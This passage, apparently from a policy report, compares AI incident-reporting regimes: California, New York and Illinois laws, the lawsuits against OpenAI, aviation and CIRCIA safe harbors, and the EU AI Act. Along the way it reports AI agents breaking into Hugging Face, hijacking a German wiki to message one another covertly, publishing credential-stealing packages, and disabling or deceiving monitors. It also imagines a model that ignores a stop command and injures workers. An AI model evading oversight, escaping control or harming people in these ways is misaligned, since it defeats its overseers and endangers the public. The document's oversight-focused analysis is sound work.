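A judge might reject all three. Because the law is about business practices, the court could instead count misleading statements or the people who received them, and for a product as widely used as ChatGPT that number could be enormous. One unreported incident under SB 53 would cost at most $1 million. The state would reach that amount here with 200 violations by each defendant, so the total under the older law could be far higher, even though its penalty per violation is tiny.

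### Florida and the eight states

Attorneys general had begun suing OpenAI before the break-in, over its chatbot's effects on users. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, was the first to sue, on June 1, 2026. He accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026).

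PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten claims in the state's suit, based on Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices as well as negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation, four times the figure in California's suit. Florida also wants changes to the product, including one that would stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without a parent's consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). Florida named Altman as a defendant, which goes further than California's suit and further than SB 53, whose penalties fall on the company.

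Eight more states sued on October 14. According to Boone's summary, they allege that ChatGPT hurts children, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia, and has coached people to kill themselves or hurt others. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

Hardly any of this would have led to an incident report under the frontier AI laws. A suicide after long conversations with a chatbot involves a death, but calling it a loss of control would stretch the term, and it doesn't fit any other kind of critical safety incident. The attorneys general didn't need a report to learn of the problem, because users and their families can see the harm and complain about it.

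### Acting without a mandatory report

Florida has no reporting law for frontier developers, and Cal OES says California's law did not produce a report on the Hugging Face break-in. Both states still sued, so an attorney general evidently doesn't need a mandatory report to bring a serious case against a developer.

A report also would not have alerted Bonta to the Hugging Face incident much sooner. OpenAI published its account on July 21, and Bonta later said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks. He still took 71 days after OpenAI's account to issue a subpoena and 118 to file a lawsuit, and a four-item form would not have shortened that by much.

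Bonta's office learned of the fifty or so incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed publicly only because a different incident had become famous and led to an investigation. If the complaint is right, the office still lacks a full list. A law that required reports of near misses would have given the state a date and description of each one as it happened. It would also have given the state a simpler case to bring, since it is easier to show that a required report is missing than that a company's answer to a subpoena is inadequate.

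A duty to report would also spread scrutiny more evenly. Pusateri's complaint that California singled out OpenAI seems partly justified, whatever the merits of the case, because Bonta drew on OpenAI's own publications, including the October disclosure about disabled monitoring. A company that had published nothing would have given him much less evidence.

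## Does it help or hurt that the office receiving reports can also sue?

California's case against OpenAI relies partly on the company's own publications, which gives other developers a reason to publish less. They can't stop filing mandatory incident reports, but they can write them with a lawsuit in mind. They are most tempted to do this where the attorney general receives the reports, because the same office can sue over the incidents.

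### How the threat of a lawsuit could spoil a report

A company has no right against self-incrimination under US law, so its report can generally be used as evidence against it unless a statute forbids that. Suppose a developer finds that a model has been tampering with its monitoring software, and the engineers suspect that a shortcut they took made this possible. If the report went to an office that only studied incidents, the engineers might describe the shortcut the next day. If it goes to an attorney general, the company's lawyers will probably hold it until the deadline and leave out the shortcut, which the form doesn't ask about. They might even decide that the tampering did not "materially" increase catastrophic risk, and file nothing.

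Fear of lawsuits can also reduce how much evidence exists. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Wei and Heim, warns that firms worried about litigation may deliberately keep fewer records. It also cites a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected their reports from discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. Physicians' answers are weak evidence of what an AI company would do, though the result is unsurprising.

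Car manufacturers have responded defensively to a regulator that could penalize them. When the rules of the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, were unclear about which documents on safety defects companies had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed and answered the agency's questions in confusing language. They also claimed that the problems were unrelated to safety, though one company later recalled vehicles for exactly the problems NHTSA had identified. The manufacturers had a motive to be evasive because they risked penalties, and the vague rules gave them the opportunity. The undefined terms in the state AI laws give developers a similar opportunity.

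### Why the power to sue might improve reporting

A company may ignore a duty that nobody can enforce. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers file 90% of the reports in the Food and Drug Administration's central database because the law requires them to. Doctors and patients can also file reports but submit far fewer.

The most direct evidence about attorneys general comes from data breaches. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 paper by Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because it deterred careless practices. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies there did not report thefts even when the intruder had also taken the encryption key. Complaints fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

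Kesari's results suggest that reporting to an office that can sue does some good, which Washington's yearly breach totals could not show. But his results don't show whether the threat of a lawsuit caused the benefit, since companies might also have improved their security because they feared publicity.

An attorney general can also compel a company to produce documents. After California's subpoena, OpenAI acknowledged many more incidents than it had made public. The researchers from METR and Redwood, who worked with OpenAI's consent, learned much more about one incident but had to accept limits on what they could examine. A subpoena seems better than cooperation for finding out how many incidents there were, but worse for finding out how one happened.

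An attorney general's independence is another advantage. Cal OES and New York's DIGIT belong to the governor's administration, and a governor may not want a public quarrel with an industry that employs many people in the state. Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad. An elected attorney general who does not supervise AI developers has less reason to avoid either. But elections also give an attorney general a reason to sue a famous company rather than talk quietly with its engineers, because a lawsuit attracts more attention.

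Both sides of this argument depend more on what the state may do with a report than on who receives it. An attorney general can enforce the duty to report without receiving the reports, provided the office can find out whether a company has filed. A company has reason to fear reporting to any office that can pass the report to the attorney general.

### What other industries do

Wei and Heim presented their study at AAAI 2026, a major AI research conference. They chose nine American industries with established reporting systems: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. From the literature on these industries and on AI governance, they identified seven choices that the designers of a reporting system have to make:

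- whether the goal is to learn from incidents or to hold someone accountable;
- who submits reports and who receives them;
- whether the system covers safety, security or violations of rights;
- how close an event must come to causing harm;
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory;
- who knows the reporter's identity;
- what the recipient does next, such as sharing the information, investigating or imposing a penalty.

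Wei and Heim then classified existing systems by these choices. Few systems try to serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for different designs. A voluntary system meant for learning fails if people expect to be fined for using it. They suggest that a government with both goals may need more than one system.

Regulators usually run the systems that companies are legally required to report to. Offices without regulatory power usually run non-punitive systems, and may find it easier to win the trust of people who report. The longer version of the study classifies 28 systems. Companies report to a US government body in six of them, and a regulator runs five of those. The exception is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents.

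By that standard, it is normal for companies to send mandatory reports to an office with enforcement powers. But the regulators in the study employ specialists who deal with the same companies year after year, whereas an attorney general's office may know little about a developer until something goes wrong. The study also shows what is common, which may not be what works best. Wei and Heim selected the systems deliberately, not at random, and did not compare their costs and benefits.

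### Aviation's confidential system

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn other airlines' pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration started a reporting program in 1975. Officials soon recognized that pilots would hesitate to report their own mistakes to an agency that can suspend their licenses, so they arranged for NASA, which does not regulate airlines, to receive the reports.

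A pilot who misreads an instruction and flies too low can send NASA a full account with a name and telephone number. NASA's analysts may call with questions. They then remove the identifying details and return the part of the form with the pilot's name, stamped with the date. The FAA and the public see only the anonymous version. FAA rules bar the agency from using the reports in enforcement, unless they concern accidents or crimes, and those reports are not kept confidential.

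Pilots who report also receive limited immunity. If the FAA learns of the error another way, such as from radar, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule. But it won't impose a fine or suspension if the pilot filed within 10 days, the violation was inadvertent and involved no accident, crime or lack of competence, and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The pilot uses the stamped slip to prove the report arrived in time.

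The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, or roughly 40,000 a year on average. Wei and Heim say it has revealed hazards that no other source had shown.

Railroads copied the system with much less success. NASA also runs the confidential program for rail workers, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads took part, and some of those withdrew because they thought it was ineffective, so having a neutral recipient is evidently not enough. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would suit AI, partly because developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programs also rely on labor unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

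Removing names may protect AI developers less than it protects the pilots who report to NASA. Each pilot is one of hundreds of thousands, but a description of an AI incident could identify the developer even without its name.

The better comparison for an AI company may be the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, under which airlines report their own violations directly to the regulator. The FAA generally forgoes a fine if the airline reports an inadvertent violation promptly, before the agency discovers it, and fixes the cause. An office with the power to punish can receive candid reports from companies if it promises leniency in advance and keeps that promise.

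NASA's system is more relevant to AI companies' employees. An engineer who had made a mistake like the one behind Anthropic's accidental break-ins might want to warn others without losing their job. Reports to California's whistleblower hotline go to the attorney general, which makes sense for an employee accusing the company but is less inviting for one admitting an error.

AI companies have their own voluntary scheme. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities, and to use it only for listed safety purposes. The pilot included Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum says such sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, and it wants most near misses to go through voluntary channels instead of mandatory reports. That arrangement would benefit its members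 and leave state officials dependent on what the companies chose to tell them.

### CIRCIA: an enforceable duty with protected reports

Congress tried to make reporting mandatory without turning the reports into evidence when it passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law in March 2022. Covered organizations in critical sectors such as energy and healthcare will have to tell CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, about a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

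Under the act, federal, state and local governments may not use information obtained solely from a company's report to CISA to regulate or penalize that company. The ban does not apply to a government that expressly lets companies meet its own reporting rules by reporting to CISA. The act also keeps the report, and any drafts and notes the company created solely to prepare it, out of court proceedings.

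The underlying facts have no such protection. Suppose a hospital reports a ransomware attack to CISA, and a patient whose records were stolen complains to the state attorney general. The attorney general can't base a case on the report, but can subpoena the hospital's security logs, which existed before the report, and sue based on them.

A company that reports an incident honestly gets protection that it could lose by waiting for a subpoena. If CISA suspects an unreported incident, it can ask the company for information and issue a subpoena if it gets no adequate answer within 72 hours. If the company ignores the subpoena, the Justice Department can take it to court. CISA can also pass what it learns from a subpoena to prosecutors or federal regulators, who may use it against the company.

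This design is clever but still untested. More than four years after Congress passed the act, nobody can say whether its protections make companies more candid. CISA was supposed to finish the detailed rule by the fall of 2025, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. It missed that deadline and held more meetings with affected groups in June 2026, as Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) describes. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1. The rule was still pending on November 10, and only federal civilian agencies had to report, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*.

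### Should AI developers get a safe harbor?

Aviation's immunity and CIRCIA's limits on evidence are both safe harbors. GovAI proposes a trial safe harbor program for AI developers, which it hopes would encourage "candid, early reporting". A trial seems sensible because the aviation and rail programs turned out so differently.

California's SB 53 has no safe harbor for incident reports, so the attorney general can use any report that Cal OES forwards. New York and Illinois do not appear to have one either. GovAI reviewed the state requirements in September 2026, after all three governors had signed their laws, and proposed piloting a safe harbor, which it would have had little reason to do if a state already had one. Texas's broader 2025 AI act does give companies a defense if they discover their own violation through testing, but it does not set up incident reporting for frontier developers.

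Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system, and penalizing negligent or deliberate misreporting. The combination is important because a developer that got protection for any report at all could file a vague paragraph and claim immunity for everything connected with the incident.

LawAI calls safe harbors that limit ordinary tort liability "a risky bet" while the size of AI's risks is uncertain and nobody has found robust ways to reduce them. Tort law lets people who are harmed sue for compensation. If a developer could escape those suits by filing a report, a worker injured by its carelessness might go uncompensated, and the developer would have less reason to be careful.

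That objection is convincing against broad immunity but much weaker against a rule like CIRCIA's. If an escaped model injured a worker, the worker could still sue and obtain the developer's logs, test results and internal messages. The report itself would be off limits, but a four-item form would add little to those records.

Near misses would be a good starting point for a pilot. Wei and Heim find broad agreement in the safety literature that people who report their own near misses should not face punishment, since they have harmed nobody. A state could require developers to report near misses and promise not to use those reports as evidence, while leaving reports of deaths and injuries unprotected. The attorney general could still penalize a developer that hid a near miss or lied about it.

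An attorney general might not need new legislation to protect developers that report incidents. The office has discretion over which cases to bring, so it could announce that it would not seek penalties from a developer that reported an inadvertent failure promptly and fixed it, much as the FAA does with airlines. This policy would be weaker than a statute because a later attorney general could abandon it. It also would not bind other states or people suing for damages.

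### Independent investigations

Another way to separate learning from punishment is to have someone who can't punish investigate. GovAI wants reporting laws to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would then have to plan how to fix the failures, with follow-up checks and a way to share the lessons across the industry. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, proposes an independent agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents.

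The NTSB shows how such an agency could work. It has no power to regulate and lets outside experts and affected companies take part in its investigations. Wei and Heim say this makes the process more cooperative, partly because companies that participate get access to information about the accident. An aircraft manufacturer's engineers can help explain why a part failed. By law, nobody can use the board's conclusions about an accident as evidence in a suit for damages. The FAA can still use its own evidence to take action against an airline.

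METR and Redwood's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in resembled such an investigation in some ways, but an independent body with legal powers could have set its own scope and demanded the records that OpenAI withheld.

Independent investigation also has drawbacks. A thorough inquiry can take a year or more, and a dangerous practice could continue if the attorney general had to wait for the findings before suing. A state should therefore let an investigation and a lawsuit proceed at the same time, even though a company facing a lawsuit will be less open with the investigators. A permanent board in each state would also be hard to justify for a few incidents a year. Hiring outside experts for each case would be cheaper, but they should not depend on the developers they investigate for other work.

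### California's separation and Illinois's simultaneous reports

| System | Who receives the report | Can the government use the report to penalize the reporter? | What happens to a reporter who hides an incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation system | A research agency | No, except for accidents and crimes | A pilot who doesn't file gets no immunity |
| CIRCIA, once its rule takes effect | CISA | Generally no, if the information comes only from the report | CISA can issue a subpoena and give the answers to prosecutors |
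| California | Cal OES, which may forward the report | Yes | The attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer |
| Illinois | IEMA-OHS and the attorney general | Yes | The state can seek a penalty |

California sends reports to a separate office, Cal OES, but doesn't limit what the attorney general can do with them. A careful lawyer at an AI company must assume that anything sent to Cal OES could reach the attorney general, and will edit the report with that in mind. California therefore risks losing much of the candor that a separate office was supposed to encourage, and its attorney general may still never see the report. Illinois probably gives up slightly more candor but ensures that its attorney general hears of every reported incident. If neither state adds a safe harbor, Illinois seems to have the better arrangement.

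The separation could still help somewhat in practice. Cal OES has been working with OpenAI and Anthropic since the summer's incidents, and engineers may speak more freely to its cybersecurity staff than to lawyers preparing a case. But if Cal OES forwarded even one report and the attorney general used it in a lawsuit, every developer would become more guarded.

The need for expertise is a reason to involve both kinds of office, or a third, since neither lawyers nor cybersecurity staff necessarily understand why a model deceived its monitors. The office that receives reports doesn't need every skill if it knows where to send them. The Coast Guard's National Response Center, for example, takes reports of many kinds of accident and sends those about oil spills to the Environmental Protection Agency and those about train accidents to the Federal Railroad Administration. A state could set up a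 similar center for AI incidents. But the Frontier Model Forum rightly warns that an office able to receive a report may not be able to act on it.

Speed matters most when people are in immediate danger, because even a small delay for legal review could lead to deaths. The separate 24-hour notice to the police or another authority already covers those cases. A state could promise not to use that notice itself as evidence, and would lose little by doing so, because the developer would still have to file an ordinary report later.

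For ordinary reports, the harm from letting the same office receive reports and sue depends on the kind of incident. If a model has injured someone, the developer probably expects the victim to sue anyway, so sending a copy of its report to the attorney general should make little difference to its candor. But if only the developer knows about a near miss, it can avoid a lawsuit by staying silent, and the state has few other ways to find out. The state would therefore gain more from protecting such a report than from being able to use it in court.

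## How does the European Union's reporting system compare?

The European Union's AI Office both receives reports about the most capable AI models and enforces the rules on their developers. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have given California's attorney general roughly the same two roles, but the AI Office has more technical staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the office has more than 140 people, with over 40 in the AI safety unit. Most of those 40 have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. California's Department of Justice planned to add eight people, none of them to study AI models.

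### Two duties to report

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets separate reporting duties for AI models and AI systems. A model is essentially a set of weights, and a system is a setup that puts a model to use. Both duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the model or system and puts it on the market under its own name.

Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that recognize people's emotions or serve as safety components in medical devices. Their providers must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. This authority checks that products follow the rules. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's nearest equivalent to frontier models. Their providers report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. According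 to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model can enter this class by matching or exceeding the capabilities of the most advanced models.

Both articles use the same definition of a serious incident, which LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* quotes and criticizes. An incident involving an AI system is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

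- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a violation of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU system has no minimum number of victims, whereas the state laws require a report of a single death only if it results from stolen model weights or a loss of control of a model.

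The EU's procedure is more detailed. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 73*, requires a provider to report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, 10 days if someone died, or two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or was a "widespread infringement" of EU law protecting individuals. The provider can send an incomplete report first and a full one later.

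The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The national authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures, and must notify the Commission of the incident even if it takes none. SB 53 gives Cal OES no deadline for acting on a report.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists an early warning system for harmful patterns and clear accountability for providers among the aims of the reporting duty. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems in other industries try to serve both purposes.

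Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires relevant information about a serious incident to be reported "without undue delay", along with "possible corrective measures". The state forms don't ask about corrective measures. The European Commission published a template for Article 55 reports in November 2025.

Providers can sign and follow a voluntary Code of Practice, which fills in some of the detail, to show that they comply with the Act. The deadlines in its safety and security chapter depend on the kind of incident. They include five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI has signed the whole code.

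### Which duties apply in December 2026

According to *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, model providers have had to report serious incidents since August 2, 2025. The Commission could not fine them until August 2, 2026. It can now fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The status of Article 73 is less clear. Its formal start date was August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect a week earlier and postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. Those rules will apply from December 2, 2027, to systems that the Act lists by use, such as emotion recognition, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products.

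The Omnibus left the start date of Article 73 unchanged but postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so Article 73 probably has no systems to apply to until December 2027. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts it as binding and in force. That may be formally correct, but a hospital whose diagnostic software injured a patient this month should not expect the software's provider to file an Article 73 report.

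The Omnibus also changed who will receive some reports. A company that developed both a high-risk system and the model inside it will usually report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The AI Office must promptly inform the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. Once the postponed rules apply, a developer like OpenAI will therefore send most of its reports to one office, whether they concern a model or a system.

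### Does the definition cover the break-in at Hugging Face?

LawAI argues that the Act's definition of a serious incident fits models poorly. The Act originally covered only AI systems with a specific purpose. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, legislators added rules for models and required model providers to report "serious incidents", but did not adapt the definition.

On a literal reading of EU law, OpenAI did not have to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in killed and injured nobody, EU law does not class Hugging Face as critical infrastructure, and no public evidence points to a serious enough violation of fundamental rights. The remaining ground for reporting is serious harm to property. For AI systems, "property" appears to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none.

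The Commission has tried to close this gap in its guidelines on general-purpose models, which also count "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents. Their examples are cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration", in which someone, or the model itself, copies the weights out of a secure environment.

A provider could argue that the guidelines cover attacks on a model, not attacks by one. LawAI answers that a model that copies itself out is the attacker, so the guidelines must cover both. A prefix in brackets is weak evidence for that reading. The Code of Practice supports the same conclusion more directly, because it requires signatories to report if their model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to a serious cybersecurity breach.

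LawAI believes neither document defines "serious" precisely. It suggests looking at how the incident happened, such as how many agents took part and whether they bypassed the controls isolating them or falsified their records. This test would suit incidents that cause little damage but involve a large loss of control. It would also leave the judgment to the provider, as the deception clause in the state laws does.

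The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so developers have a practical reason to follow them. A developer could still argue in court that the Act did not require a report that the guidelines call for.

A model's release status creates another problem, because the Act applies most clearly to models on the EU market. OpenAI said the internal model mainly responsible for the break-in was never meant for public release. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on July 9, 2026, after the incident had begun and before the agents compromised Hugging Face. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement was enough to bring the incident under the Act. On that reading, the report also had to cover the internal model, because it would hardly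 contain the "relevant information" if it left out the model behind the main intrusion.

If only unreleased models had taken part, OpenAI would have had a stronger case that it did not have to report the incident under EU rules. SB 53 is better on this point because it covers a frontier model from the start of training. But it applies only to models above a computing threshold, and LawAI notes that public data does not show whether the internal model exceeded it. So even if the agents had injured someone, OpenAI might have been able to argue that neither law covered the main model, because it was below California's threshold and had not been released in Europe.

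*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a paper from the policy institute cep, urges the European Commission to clarify how it will treat incidents that arise before a model reaches the market. It points out that aviation investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as those involving certified aircraft.

### What OpenAI reported, and what followed

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face break-in. It is unclear whether OpenAI thought the Act required this, so the notification is weak evidence that the European duty works better than California's.

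The definition alone does not easily explain OpenAI's later reporting decisions. OpenAI filed a separate report about the German website that its agents had taken over in the spring. The Next Web recounts that the agents used the site, a dormant wiki, for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. They stole nothing, and nobody has shown any measurable harm. Yet OpenAI apparently did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. That incident looks much more like a cybersecurity breach than the wiki takeover does. LawAI suggests that the unclear scope of the duty may be part of the reason. OpenAI has also not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

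The wiki report shows a weakness in Article 55. Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI reported the incident "without undue delay" because they don't know when it sent the report. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed on September 7 that the report had arrived, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). He would not say when OpenAI had sent it. OpenAI had publicly confirmed the incident on September 5, and Reuters found that its leaders had known for weeks.

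Outside researchers had discovered the takeover, not OpenAI or the AI Office.

In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about the summer's break-ins. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

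Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies. The possible violation is a failure to assess risks properly during internal research, not a failure to report. Lawyers doubt that the Act covers such a failure, because it exempts research activities and both sets of break-ins happened during tests.

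California's attorney general sued OpenAI without a mandatory report, while the European Commission was still asking questions. The comparison is a little unfair to the Commission, because its enforcement powers over model providers began only in August.

### Europe and the three states compared

| | EU, models with systemic risk | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death, or serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; in the Commission's reading, also serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer |
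| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; under the code, five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Receiving office | The AI Office | Cal OES in California; DIGIT in New York; IEMA-OHS and the attorney general in Illinois |
| Follow-up | The Commission can request information and corrective measures | The attorney general can subpoena records |
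| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million; $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois |

The European trigger is broader than the state laws' on almost every point except deception. If a developer caught a model disabling its monitors and nobody was harmed, the state laws might require a report because catastrophic risk had increased. The Act's definition would not obviously cover the event unless it was also a cybersecurity breach. LawAI wants the AI Office to clarify that providers must report a material increase in any systemic risk listed in the code, including loss of control.

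Neither system covers most near misses. Schwab and colleagues explain that the Code of Practice defines a near miss but lets the provider judge how much it matters. A near miss is most likely to reach the AI Office in an update to the provider's safety documents, which happens only if the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that the near miss has materially undermined its case for accepting the model's risks.

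Suppose a developer that has signed the code finds on April 5, 2027, that its model has escaped its control, attacked a clinic's computers and injured a patient. New York and Illinois would require a report by April 8. The code allows five days for a cybersecurity breach, so its deadline would be April 10, and California allows 15 days, so its deadline would be April 20. The developer would have to prepare a report for Brussels well before California's was due. It could easily send Cal OES the same facts, though SB 53 would not require all of them.

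The European system is clearly stronger on follow-up. LawAI finds nothing in SB 53 that lets Cal OES require a technical investigation or a second report. The European Commission can fine a model provider that supplies incomplete information or refuses to take corrective measures. California's attorney general can also demand documents, but has to go to court to enforce the demand or to make a company change its testing. Still, the EU does not require an independent investigation of an incident, and GovAI criticizes it for not making developers routinely share the lessons with one another.

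For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, an EU fine of 3% would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this protects companies much less than CIRCIA's rule against using a report to penalize the company that filed it. LawAI suggests that the AI Office could promise to treat providers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and to monitor them instead of punishing them. The AI Office could do this through guidance, without a new law.

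European reports might also help American officials. LawAI points out that Article 78(5) of the Act lets EU regulators share information with their American counterparts. It is uncertain whether those counterparts could include a state attorney general. If they could, California might have received OpenAI's account of the break-in from Brussels, even though California law did not require one.

### How rare these duties are

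As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. California did the same in September 2025, but few other governments had done so a year later.

Schwab and colleagues checked the rules of twenty jurisdictions as of July 30, 2026. They counted the EU, France and Germany separately and left out the United States and China, where developers build most of the leading models. Ten of the twenty had no reporting duty of their own. France and Germany rely on EU law, and the other eight had no reporting duty at all: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates.

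The survey breaks a reporting duty into four parts: the recipient, the trigger, the deadline and the consequence of not filing. It identifies 27 provisions that impose or recommend some kind of reporting, 19 of which specify no consequence for not reporting. Only three give both a deadline and a consequence. Two are the EU's rules for high-risk systems, in Article 73 and the Omnibus. The third is a Brazilian resolution that gives courts 72 hours to report problems with generative AI.

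Article 55 isn't among the three, because it requires reporting "without undue delay" rather than within a fixed period. Schwab and colleagues argue that nobody can breach a duty that has no stated period. This seems too strong, since a court could surely find that a six-month silence was undue delay, though it would have much more trouble finding that a three-week silence was.

Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions currently has a law requiring AI providers to report serious incidents. South Korea has a binding law for general-purpose AI providers, but its incident reporting rule is in voluntary guidance for financial companies. Under that guidance, companies should report when an incident might occur and threaten the financial system, which is a lower threshold than any in the American state laws. India has chosen not to use penalties, at least for its planned national database of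 AI incidents, so that people will report more freely.

The survey counts three binding duties on providers, all from the EU. Under the Omnibus, the two for high-risk systems probably can't apply before December 2027, so Article 55 is the only one with any practical effect today, and it is the one without a fixed deadline.

Schwab and colleagues also found no rule in the twenty jurisdictions requiring officials to combine reports from different providers. Each company reports on its own models. If three developers reported the same weakness to the AI Office in the same month, a good analyst would probably notice, but the law would not require anyone to compare the reports.

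## How would state reports fit with a federal system and with each other?

In Europe, a developer reports an incident involving its most capable models mainly to the AI Office. In the United States, from January 1, 2027, it may have to report the same incident to four state offices: Cal OES in California, DIGIT in New York, and both IEMA-OHS and the attorney general in Illinois. Two bills introduced in Congress in the summer of 2026 would create a federal reporting duty, and one would also end the state duties.

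### One injury, four state reports

Suppose a frontier model runs the robots in an Ohio warehouse. At 9 a.m. on Tuesday, February 2, 2027, the developer's engineers find strong evidence that the model ignored a command to stop and injured two workers. The same model is still running robots elsewhere, so other people are in imminent danger.

| Deadline | Who must hear from the developer | Rule |
|---|---|---|
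| Wednesday, February 3, 9 a.m. | The police or another suitable authority | The 24-hour notice in all three state laws |
| Friday, February 5, 9 a.m. | DIGIT, IEMA-OHS and the Illinois attorney general | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Wednesday, February 17 | Cal OES | 15 days from discovery |

The reporting requirements overlap, which reduces the work of complying with them. One call to the right police force could probably satisfy all three 24-hour rules. The state forms require the same four items, so a lawyer could send nearly the same page to all four offices.

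The bigger problem is that the offices can end up with different records of the same event. Suppose the engineers learn on February 9 that a network fault kept the stop command from reaching the robots. The developer may then conclude that it never lost control of the model and decide not to report to Cal OES. The other three offices would have a report of an incident missing from California's files.

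Each state removes companies' names from its yearly summary, so a reader who finds one loss of control in each of three summaries can't tell whether there were three incidents or one. The state offices could fix this by agreeing on a shared reference number for each incident. They have enough control over their forms to do so without new legislation.

Ohio's attorney general, whose state the injured workers live in, would receive none of these reports.

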